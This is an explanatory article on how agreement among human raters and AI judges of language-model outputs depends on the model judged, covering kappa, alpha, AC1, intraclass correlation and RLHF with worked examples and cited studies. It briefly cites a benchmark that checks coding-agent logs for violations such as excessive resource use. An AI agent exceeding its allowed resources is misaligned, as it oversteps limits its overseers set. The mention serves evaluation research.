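# Does agreement between evaluators depend on the model being judged?

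## What is being measured when evaluators agree?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same things reach the same verdict. Psychologists and medical researchers developed most measures of it, for cases such as two clinicians diagnosing the same patient. Developers of language models now use these measures too, because much of what people want from a model (a helpful answer, a faithful summary, a suitable tone) has no answer key, so somebody has to judge the output. Typically, a developer asks several people to judge the same outputs, calculates how well they agree, and publishes the figure with the results as a sign that the judgements deserve some trust.

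The word *evaluator* covers both people and the models that now do some of their work. A *rater* is a person who scores or compares outputs. An *AI judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to do the same job. A *reward model* is a network that developers train on preference labels to give any output a numerical score, and they use those scores to train another model.

### The policy and its outputs

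A language model does not store one fixed answer to each question. It assigns probabilities to possible answers, and what the user reads is a draw from them. Researchers call a model viewed in this way a *policy*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt. The draw happens one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is a product:

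$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The sampling temperature controls how random the draws are. Before each draw, the software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If the only two candidate tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. Near zero, repeated runs give almost the same text. A developer can therefore change the policy, in the sense of the distribution, without retraining the model. More often, the distribution changes because of training, and its gradual change as training proceeds is called *policy drift*.

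Evaluators usually either score a single output or choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. A five-point scoring scale might run from 1, for incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for correct, clear and notably helpful. Some comparison interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which output was preferred. The preferred output may still be a bad answer, since the rater may be choosing between two wrong ones.

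### How preferences become training

Comparisons are also the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tuning a model towards outputs that people prefer. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions and take four steps:

1. They sample two or more outputs from the model for each of many prompts.
2. Raters, or AI judges in their place, mark which output they prefer.
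3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices.
4. They train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Each output has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

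$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

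For the fourth step the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the old one did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows large when the new policy favours outputs that the starting policy would hardly ever have produced. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this counts. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Developers need some restraint because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it can fail on outputs unlike those it was fitted to.

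Even with the penalty, the final policy differs from the one whose outputs the raters read. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between offline and online RLHF. In offline RLHF, developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, which may come from an earlier version of the model. In online RLHF, they keep collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, at considerable cost. Lambert reports that preference labels work best when the outputs being compared come from the model being trained or a closely related one, though he adds that the evidence for this is not well documented.

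### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people who pay no attention at all will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed raw agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose raters A and B each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail.

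| | B: pass | B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: fail | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raters A and B both pass 45 of the 100 outputs and both fail 35, so $p_o$ = 0.80. A passes 60% of outputs and B passes 50%. If each rater passed outputs at random at those same rates, they would both pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of outputs and both fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so $p_c$ = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

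Since A passes ten more outputs than B, they must differ on at least ten, so raw agreement on this table cannot exceed 90% and kappa cannot exceed 0.80. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum, which would give 0.75 here. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) notes that researchers have largely forgotten this advice. It also lists the verbal labels that different statisticians attach to kappa. A value of 0.60 is "substantial" on one widely used scale and "intermediate to good" on another. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) argue that the distribution of the data affects kappa so heavily that nobody can compare its values between studies except in broad terms.

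*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and on an ordered scale can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. For the pass/fail table above, it also comes to 0.60. Partial credit for near misses makes a difference only when the scale has more than two steps. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, had three raters score correctness from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score on only 55.8% of items, yet alpha was 0.687 because many of the splits were between 1 and 2. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was lower on the same ratings because it treats a split between 1 and 2 as just as large a disagreement as one between 0 and 2.

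*Gwet's AC* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two verdicts, the chance term is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average pass rate of the two raters. In the table, $q$ is 0.55, the chance term is 0.495 and the coefficient is again 0.60. This plain version is called AC1, and AC2 adds partial credit for ordered scores. Gwet designed the coefficient for lopsided data, where kappa can be low merely because errors are rare. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests language models as sources of political information, shows how far kappa and AC1 can differ. Its three AI judges were unanimous on 93% of the impartiality items, almost all of which passed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.292, while AC1 for the German and Dutch material was about 0.95.

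Statisticians disagree about which of these coefficients to prefer. Silveira and Siqueira calculated eleven measures on more than a million possible two-by-two tables and ranked AC1 near the top, with kappa among the problematic ones. However, their benchmark was a coefficient that for such tables equals raw agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which favored measures that stay close to raw agreement. Geijer and colleagues warn that AC1 and kappa do not share a scale and that the verbal labels made for kappa do not suit AC1. Reporting an AC1 of 0.9 instead of a kappa of 0.3 is therefore not evidence that the raters agreed more.

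For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which divides the variation in scores according to where it comes from:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

In the "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation, the numerator is the variance due to real differences between outputs, and the denominator adds variance from differences in rater strictness and residual variance. The "consistency" version drops the strictness term, because a uniformly harsh rater still puts the outputs in the right order. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency figure above the absolute one reveals a systematic difference between raters. Researchers must also state whether the figure describes a single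 rater or the average of several, since averaging cancels some individual error and raises the result.

The Pearson correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. If evaluator A gives three outputs scores of 2, 3 and 4, and evaluator B gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, and so is the consistency version of the intraclass correlation. Raw agreement is zero, and the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation is 0.67. Any of these could be the right number to report, depending on the purpose, because B's higher scores don't affect how the outputs rank but do change which ones meet a cut-off of 4.

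Differences of this size occur in ordinary evaluations of language models. For *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise the themes in about 13,000 comments from an employee survey. People and AI judges then rated on a three-point scale how well the parts of each summary matched. Raw agreement between the human ratings and those of one AI judge, Claude 2.1, was 79%, while Cohen's kappa was 0.41 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 or 0.60, depending on whether it treated the three points as ordered. An agreement score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

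### Reliability and validity

In statistics, agreement and reliability are different. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the evaluators. The intraclass correlation estimates this share. Geijer and colleagues describe reliability as how well a measurement distinguishes one case from another. Raters can agree closely even when their scores don't reliably distinguish the outputs. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored the written justifications of three language models from 0 to 10. On coherence, their scores differed by an average of only 0.46 points, and 92% of pairs fell within one point of each other, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance. The scores varied so little that the differences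 between annotators were about as large as the differences between items.

*Validity*, meaning whether scores track the quality they are meant to measure, is separate from agreement. For example, two raters might check ten answers about drug doses without opening a reference book, and pass only the answers that read fluently. Six of the answers are fluent and right, two are fluent and wrong, and two are clumsy and right. Both raters pass the same eight and fail the same two, so raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but they are wrong about four of the ten answers. No measure of agreement can detect *shared errors*, the mistakes that several evaluators make together, because the evaluators' verdicts match just as they would if all of them were right.

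Evaluators may agree because they share an error, and ratings from AI judges give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Bedemariam and colleagues collected ratings in which two AI judges, Claude 2.1 and Titan Express, agreed with each other on 91% of items but with the human ratings on only 79% and 78%, respectively. This doesn't prove that the two judges shared an error, since the human ratings were also opinions. But their agreement with each other would have made them look more reliable as a panel than their agreement with people justified.

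In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked language models to infer from a question how expert the person asking it was, and treated five runs of each method as five raters. On a set of school science questions, one method reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, largely because it answered "Unknown" 94% of the time.

Checking whether a judgment is valid requires a standard to compare it with. A sum or a line of code has a right answer, but a judgment of helpfulness or tone can often be compared only with other opinions. Geijer and colleagues describe the same difficulty in judging the quality of medical images, where studies assess reliability instead of validity because they have no reference standard. Language model evaluation relies so heavily on agreement figures for much the same reason.

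Each of these figures comes from verdicts on a particular set of outputs from a particular policy. Published evaluations nevertheless tend to present the figure as a property of the raters or the task, as when a developer writes that raters reach a kappa of 0.6 on summaries. The question is whether agreement changes when the raters, instructions and prompts stay the same and only the policy changes, through further training, a higher temperature or a switch to another company's model. If it does, a developer cannot assume that a reliability figure from last year's model applies to ratings of this year's. A benchmark that uses one panel to compare two models may also measure one more precisely than the other. In RLHF, training the policy on preference labels could make later labels more or less reliable.

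## Why would agreement depend on the outputs?

Measured agreement between raters can differ greatly from one model to another, even if the raters are always equally careful and their errors are the same size whatever they are reading. This is because agreement also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, how close in quality the two outputs in each comparison are, and how common bad outputs are. A model's style may also affect how well real raters judge.

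### Quality spread

Suppose that every output has a true quality, and that a rater's score is this quality plus a random error. If all the raters are equally strict and err independently, the intraclass correlation reduces to

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{spread}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spread}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The *quality spread* is how much the outputs differ in true quality, and the *rater noise* is how much one rater's errors vary. Both enter the formula as variances. In the table, the noise variance stays at 1 and only the spread changes. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

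| Spread variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Average difference between two raters' scores for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.1 points |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.1 points |

The raters are equally accurate in all three rows, and their scores for the same output differ by about 1.1 points. Rater error of that size hardly changes the order of outputs that range over several points, but it causes most of the variation in scores when most outputs lie within half a point of the average.

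Training can narrow the spread in quality among a model's answers. An early version may answer some prompts well and others badly, while a later version answers nearly all of them competently. Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, though answers to different prompts may still vary widely in quality.

The spread also depends on which outputs the researcher pools. If two policies' outputs each have a spread variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1, reliability is 0.50 for either policy alone. If the policies' average quality differs by 2 points, pooling equal numbers of outputs from both doubles the spread variance to 2 and raises reliability to 0.67. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to compare AI judges with human raters, and describes the spread term as a measure of how much the judged models differ in quality.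 In such a design, adding one very poor model would tend to make the judges look more reliable.

Researchers can estimate the two variances separately if each output has several scores. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains how to do this with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Kishore's example uses simulated data in which three human raters score 120 requests written by learners of English. Real differences between the requests have a variance of 0.871, and errors that change their order have a variance of 0.391. The reliability of a single rater's ranking is therefore 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. Readers need both variances, not just this ratio, to tell whether low reliability comes from noisy raters or from similar outputs.

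### Quality gap

Comparisons have a similar dependence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better of two outputs with a probability $p$ that depends on the *quality gap*, the difference between their hidden scores. Two raters who choose independently agree if both pick the better output or both pick the worse one:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}}}$$

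| Quality gap | One rater picks the better output | Two raters agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

Raters agree little when the gap is small. At a gap of 0.5, each rater has a real ability to find the better output, but two raters agree only slightly more often than if they were guessing. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect. If the outputs appear in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater picks the better output. Like raw agreement, kappa then depends only on the gap.

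A published agreement rate averages over all the gaps in the comparisons. When both outputs come from one policy, the gaps are small if the policy answers consistently. When they come from two policies, the gaps also depend on how far apart the policies are. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured this with five experts who ranked research reports from six AI systems. The experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between two of the strongest systems, one of them a fine-tuned variant of the other. They agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the systems that came first and last in their overall ranking. For agreement between the experts and an AI judge, the contrast was larger, 43.4% against 83.7%. (Hwang and colleagues allowed ties and counted a tie against a preference as a disagreement, so agreement could fall below 50%.)

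The result is in the direction the formula predicts, but the comparison is not a clean test. Hwang and colleagues used the experts' own rankings to classify systems as close or distinct, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The two distinct systems also differed in purpose and design, so something other than the quality gap may have made them easier to tell apart.

*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, groups individual comparisons by the difference between an AI judge's scores for the two submissions. The judge and the human annotators preferred the same submission in 46.7% of cases when the scores were less than two points apart, 58.2% when they were two to five points apart, and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart. The lowest figure comes from 306 comparisons and is within sampling error of 50%. The benchmark's developers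 concluded that they should treat margins below two points as ties. Because the judge's own scores determine the bands, its errors can put a pair in the wrong one, but they can't explain a rise in agreement this steep.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each output a single hidden score, so it treats every disagreement as a random slip. But raters also disagree because they have different tastes. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generation, one annotator judged all 750 pairs of videos twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed on 66.9% on average. If random slips were the only cause, an equally skilled colleague would agree with this annotator about as often as the annotator did on a second pass. The annotator may have remembered some of the earlier choices, and one person is a small sample, but the 23-point difference suggests that the annotators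 had consistently different tastes. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) accounts for such differences by adding parameters for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. A policy can therefore lower agreement without any change in average quality, by producing outputs that divide people with different tastes.

### Prevalence

When raters give a pass or a fail, the *prevalence* of bad outputs (the share of all outputs that are bad) matters. If two raters each judge 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad outputs correctly, with independent errors, both are right on 81% of outputs and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of outputs, whatever the prevalence. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 outputs from a weak policy and 1,000 from a much better one.

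| | Half of the outputs are bad | 5% of the outputs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters fail the output | 410 | 50 |
| Both raters pass it | 410 | 770 |
| The raters split | 180 | 180 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 50% | 76% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With the better policy, both raters pass most outputs, so chance agreement is higher and the same 82% agreement produces a lower kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990) and a companion paper from the same year.

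Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives a formula for kappa that makes the cause plain. For two raters who are each right with probability $a$, when a share $q$ of the outputs is bad, it simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{(2a-1)^2\, q(1-q)}{(2a-1)^2\, q(1-q) + a(1-a)}$$

This is the variance ratio again. The term $q(1-q)$ is the variance in quality when each output is either good or bad, and $a(1-a)$ is the noise from the raters' mistakes. Making bad outputs rarer reduces the variance in quality but not the noise. In the example, the numerator falls from 0.16 to 0.03 while the noise stays at 0.09.

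Recent work still shows large effects of this kind. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators per language whether benchmark questions depended on cultural knowledge. On 100 Danish questions, the annotators were unanimous 84% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25 because 277 of the 300 ratings fell in one category. Gwet's AC1 was 0.88. On 100 Estonian questions, where both categories were common, unanimity was slightly higher at 91%, but kappa was 0.83. The Danish and Estonian annotators were different people, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. The items were also exam and quiz questions rather than model outputs.

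*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) is closer to the case of a fixed panel and a changing policy. Kanke asked four language models to deflect claims with rhetorical fallacies, and the same two AI judges scored almost 24,000 responses with one rubric. The judges' kappa on whether a response contained any fallacy was 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.7, which used a fallacy in about half of its responses. Kappa was 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.28 for Grok 4.3, which each used one in more than 99% of their responses, but AC1 was above 0.95 for both.

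Another rubric item asked whether a response contained a fallacy without a label or disclaimer. The judges disagreed on only 0.2% of Claude's responses and 1.0% of Grok's, yet kappa was much lower for Claude (0.57) than for Grok (0.98). Only 0.3% of Claude's responses contained such a fallacy, compared with 69% of Grok's, so a few disagreements were enough to lower Claude's kappa sharply. Someone who saw only the kappas would wrongly conclude that the judges had more trouble agreeing about Claude.

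Some researchers respond by changing the coefficient. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges with human raters on legal research tools and recommends Gwet's AC2 over Krippendorff's alpha when the ratings are lopsided. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when somebody is guessing, and that raters who put nearly everything in one category are probably not guessing much. Gwet's coefficients avoid the collapse but still depend on the policy. In the table above, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 with no change in the raters.

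Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions on real data. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models look for numerical limits attached to company debt in 15,600 annual filings, then changed a rule about which documents counted. Each model initially flagged between 20% and 22% of filings, and that share rose by about three percentage points after the change, while the rate of disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models.

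Raw agreement is constant in the worked example only because the raters are equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Raters might instead pass 95% of good outputs but catch only 70% of bad ones, which is plausible when the faults are subtle. In that case, as the share of bad outputs drops from 50% to 5%, raw agreement rises from 74% to 89% while kappa falls from 0.45 to 0.27. Two developers could therefore report opposite trends for the same raters and the same improving model if one used raw agreement and the other used kappa.

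### When the outputs change the raters

Raters are probably noisier on some outputs than on others, though we have so far assumed that they are equally noisy on all of them. A long answer adds noise because it takes more effort to check than a short one. A difficult subject may also add noise by leaving raters guessing. A confident tone may instead give raters a shared error by leading them all to miss the same mistake.

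Some evidence suggests that longer outputs make judgments noisier. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges read the logs of coding agents and looked for violations such as excessive use of computing resources. Several judges had a kappa near or below zero against human annotators, mostly because violations were rare. Disagreements were also concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and the developers suspect that the judges lost track of how much the agent had used. They infer this from the judges' written reasoning and did not vary the length experimentally, so another possible explanation is that long runs contain more borderline cases.

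Noise may also depend on where an output falls on the scale. Annotators for *SHOE* (2026) rated the similarity of human–object interactions from 0 to 4. They agreed strongly on items whose most common rating was 0 or 4, and less on items in the middle. Part of this difference arises because a rater who is unsure about a 4 can err only downwards. If a policy's outputs improve from mediocre to excellent, agreement on such a scale could therefore rise simply because the ratings move away from the middle.

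Noise lowers reliability, but a shared error can raise it. Kishore built such an error into the simulated data by making the AI judges, but not the human raters, reward longer responses. Each standard deviation of extra length (about ten words) raised the judges' scores by 0.23 points more than the human raters' scores. Because every judge made the same mistake, the analysis counted it as a real difference between responses, and the spread variance was 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the human raters. The measures of reliability and agreement did not reveal the error. A simulation cannot establish how large such errors are in practice, but this one shows that part of an apparently reliable signal can be length.

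### Telling the causes apart

Agreement can therefore change from one policy to another for four reasons: the spread of quality changes, the gaps in quality change, bad outputs become more or less common, or the raters judge better or worse. Their judgments can get worse through more noise or a shared error. The table shows the pattern to look for when raters move from an older policy to a newer one.

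| Cause | Effect on agreement | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower quality spread | Reliability of scores falls | Two raters' scores for the same output are no further apart in points |
| Smaller quality gaps | Agreement on comparisons falls | Raters detect deliberately inserted errors as often as before |
| Rarer bad outputs | Kappa falls, while AC1 may rise | Raters are as accurate as before on good outputs and on bad ones |
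| Changed judgement: more noise | Any measure can fall | Scores for the same output move further apart, and raters miss more inserted errors |
| Changed judgement: shared error | Any measure can rise | Verdicts depart from a reference standard in the same direction |

Smaller gaps and noisier raters are the hardest causes to separate. Adding a noise scale $s$ to the Bradley–Terry model gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}/s})$, which depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the noise. A developer who has only comparisons between the new policy's outputs cannot tell which has happened, no matter how many comparisons there are. Asking raters to repeat their choices doesn't distinguish them either, because raters contradict themselves more often both when the outputs are closer in quality and when they read less carefully.

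The developer needs a quality gap of known size, and can create one by inserting a single factual error into a copy of an output. Raters then choose the better version. If they catch this kind of error in 90% of the older policy's outputs but only 75% of the newer policy's, the new outputs are harder to judge. If the detection rate is the same but agreement on ordinary comparisons has fallen, the likelier explanation is that the outputs being compared are closer in quality. The developer can also mix in some of the older policy's outputs, since falling agreement on those would mean that the raters had changed.

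Repeated scores are more informative than repeated choices because they measure noise in points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two AI judges score responses to 29 questions over 50 trials. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variation in scores came from a judge giving different scores on the same question. That percentage would have been smaller if the responses had differed more in quality, because it is a share of total variation. To compare judges' noise between policies, a researcher should use the variance in squared points rather than the percentage.

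Rerunning a judge also doesn't reveal errors that it makes every time. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of the same judge with the same prompt produced a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. When the analysis also treated the choice of judge and prompt as sources of error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74.

Shared errors are even harder to catch, because they don't show up in agreement figures and the only way to find them is to check the source. Gun had other AI systems read the full text of 220 filings in which all four models had found no debt limit, and those systems found a limit in 16.

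### Is the effect only arithmetic?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it matters. Spread, gap and prevalence change an agreement statistic without changing anyone's judgement, so their effects might seem to be flaws in the statistic rather than facts about evaluation. On this view, a statistician should correct for them and report the raters' real quality, which depends only on the raters.

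The sceptic is right in one case, when a developer wants to check whether raters understood the instructions. The spread of the outputs interferes with that check, so a low reliability figure on very similar outputs is no reason to retrain the raters. The difference in points between two raters' scores would be a better guide.

Most other uses depend on both the outputs and the raters, and pass marks are the clearest case. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable for an AI judge. A judge with a noise variance of 1 would pass on outputs with a spread variance of 4, but the same judge would fail on outputs with a spread variance of 1. The two raters in the prevalence example would meet a kappa threshold of 0.60 on the weak policy and fall well below it on the strong one. A developer who applied either rule would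 reject competent evaluators because the model had improved.

The effect also determines how many ratings a developer needs. Averaging $k$ independent raters divides the noise variance by $k$. With a noise variance of 1, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes one rater when the spread variance is 4, four raters when it is 1, and sixteen when it is 0.25. The raters are equally good in all three cases, but outputs that are close in quality are harder to put in order. Correcting the statistic would therefore not reduce the number of ratings needed.

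Reliability also limits how well automatic measures can appear to perform. According to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), a predictor's correlation with a set of ratings can't be expected to exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. The limit is 0.89 when reliability is 0.80 and 0.45 when it is 0.20. An AI judge's correlation with human scores could therefore halve from one policy to the next without the judge becoming any worse.

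When the outputs compared in RLHF are closer in quality, more of the preference labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on those labels has less to learn from.

A low kappa on a nearly faultless policy matters in practice, even though it is the case that looks most like a mathematical accident. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), three AI judges labelled the kinds of treatment recommended in a set of answers. On one label that almost never applied, they agreed often but kappa was low, and the paper takes this as evidence that they did not agree on which answers should carry the label. The worked example supports that reading. When half of the outputs are bad and one rater fails an output, the other fails it too 82% of the time. When 5% are bad, the second rater agrees only 36% of the time, and most of the outputs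 that either rater fails are good. The two raters are then much less useful to a developer who wants to find and fix the bad outputs, though a developer who wants only the average failure rate could correct for this if the raters' accuracy were known.

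## Does agreement between human raters change from one model to another?

Agreement between human raters differs from one model to another, sometimes by a lot. The direction of the difference depends on what the raters judge, and in some cases on which agreement coefficient the researchers calculate. Several studies have measured agreement for different models, but few set out to do so. Most of the figures come from appendices, where researchers report agreement as a check on their raters and happen to split it by model.

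### Comparisons between closely matched outputs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They hired labellers to choose the better of two summaries and judged some of the same pairs themselves. They excluded pairs on which either person was indifferent, so someone choosing at random would agree with another person half the time.

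| Summaries compared | Researchers with each other | Labellers with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-temperature samples from one policy trained with reinforcement learning | about 65% | about 65% (least proficient labellers) |
| Two summaries from a smaller supervised model | 73% ± 4 | 77% ± 2 |
| A high-temperature sample from a supervised model and the summary written by a person | about 80% | about 85% (most proficient labellers) |

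The researchers' figures are the better guide, because the labellers' range mixes the difficulty of the comparison with the skill of the labeller. With chance agreement at 50%, a rise in agreement from 65% to 80% raises kappa from 0.30 to 0.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to an increase in the typical quality gap from about 1.2 to 2.1. The researchers were no more careful with one kind of pair than with the other. But when they discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so how people work together can affect agreement more than the outputs do.

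The first two rows come close to a measurement of policy drift. Both summaries in each pair come from the same policy, and the policy in the first row has been through reinforcement learning. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time in the first row and 73% in the second. But the 73% has a standard error of four points, and the 65% is probably no more precise, since it is based on fewer researcher labels. The sampling temperature may also have differed. A drop is what one would expect if training had made the policy's outputs more alike, but this one could easily be chance.

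Meta's 2023 evaluation of its Llama 2 chat models found the same pattern when raters compared different models instead of samples from one model. Three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale, over about 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models they were comparing. It was near the bottom of that range when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT (Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%), and near the top when one model was clearly better, as with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Falcon 40B. The experts who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues in 2026 showed the same tendency, so the effect also occurs with newer models.

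Meta also had people rate the safety of single responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and they agreed more about the better-behaved models. AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 for the Llama 2 chat models. It was lower in batches where the model often broke the safety rules, as Vicuna did. The prevalence effect probably explains part of this difference, though it would have lowered kappa for the better-behaved models. In the same evaluation, then, people agreed less about the best models when comparing them for helpfulness and more when checking them for violations.

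### When there is less to tell apart

Agreement can also collapse because a model has become so good that the difference raters are looking for disappears. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people whether short passages were written by a person or a machine. The machine was GPT-2 for half of the raters and GPT-3 for the other half. Each combination of model and text type had its own 130 raters, who each read five passages drawn from 50 human and 50 machine texts.

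| | Accuracy: GPT-2 | Accuracy: GPT-3 | Krippendorff's alpha: GPT-2 | Krippendorff's alpha: GPT-3 | "Definitely" answers: GPT-2 | "Definitely" answers: GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 52% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 51% | 52% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50% | 51% |

Alpha was lower with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 for all three types of text, but it was already low with GPT-2, and Clark and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it. The drop in accuracy is better established. Raters did significantly better than chance with GPT-2, at 58% overall, and no better than chance with GPT-3. Their confidence barely changed. About half of the answers were "definitely" in every condition, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed that their judgements had become guesses.

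The raters also agreed slightly more than their accuracy can explain. If two people each identify 57% of news passages correctly and make their errors independently, the expected kappa is about 0.02, but the observed alpha was 0.09. The raters may have been responding to the same irrelevant features. Clark and colleagues coded a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 conditions and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Short training sessions for 1,170 new raters helped little, and the best of three methods raised accuracy only to 55%. The difficulty therefore seems to lie largely in the texts, although better training might have helped more.

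Different people rated the two models, but with 130 raters per condition, a few unusual individuals are unlikely to have caused the drop. This is harder to rule out in smaller studies. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan, 2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote dictionary examples in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little text online. Two native speakers of each language rated 100 examples. The average overall rating was 4.68 out of 5 for French, 4.41 for Indonesian and 3.74 for Tetun. Agreement was highest for Tetun, the language with the lowest-rated examples.

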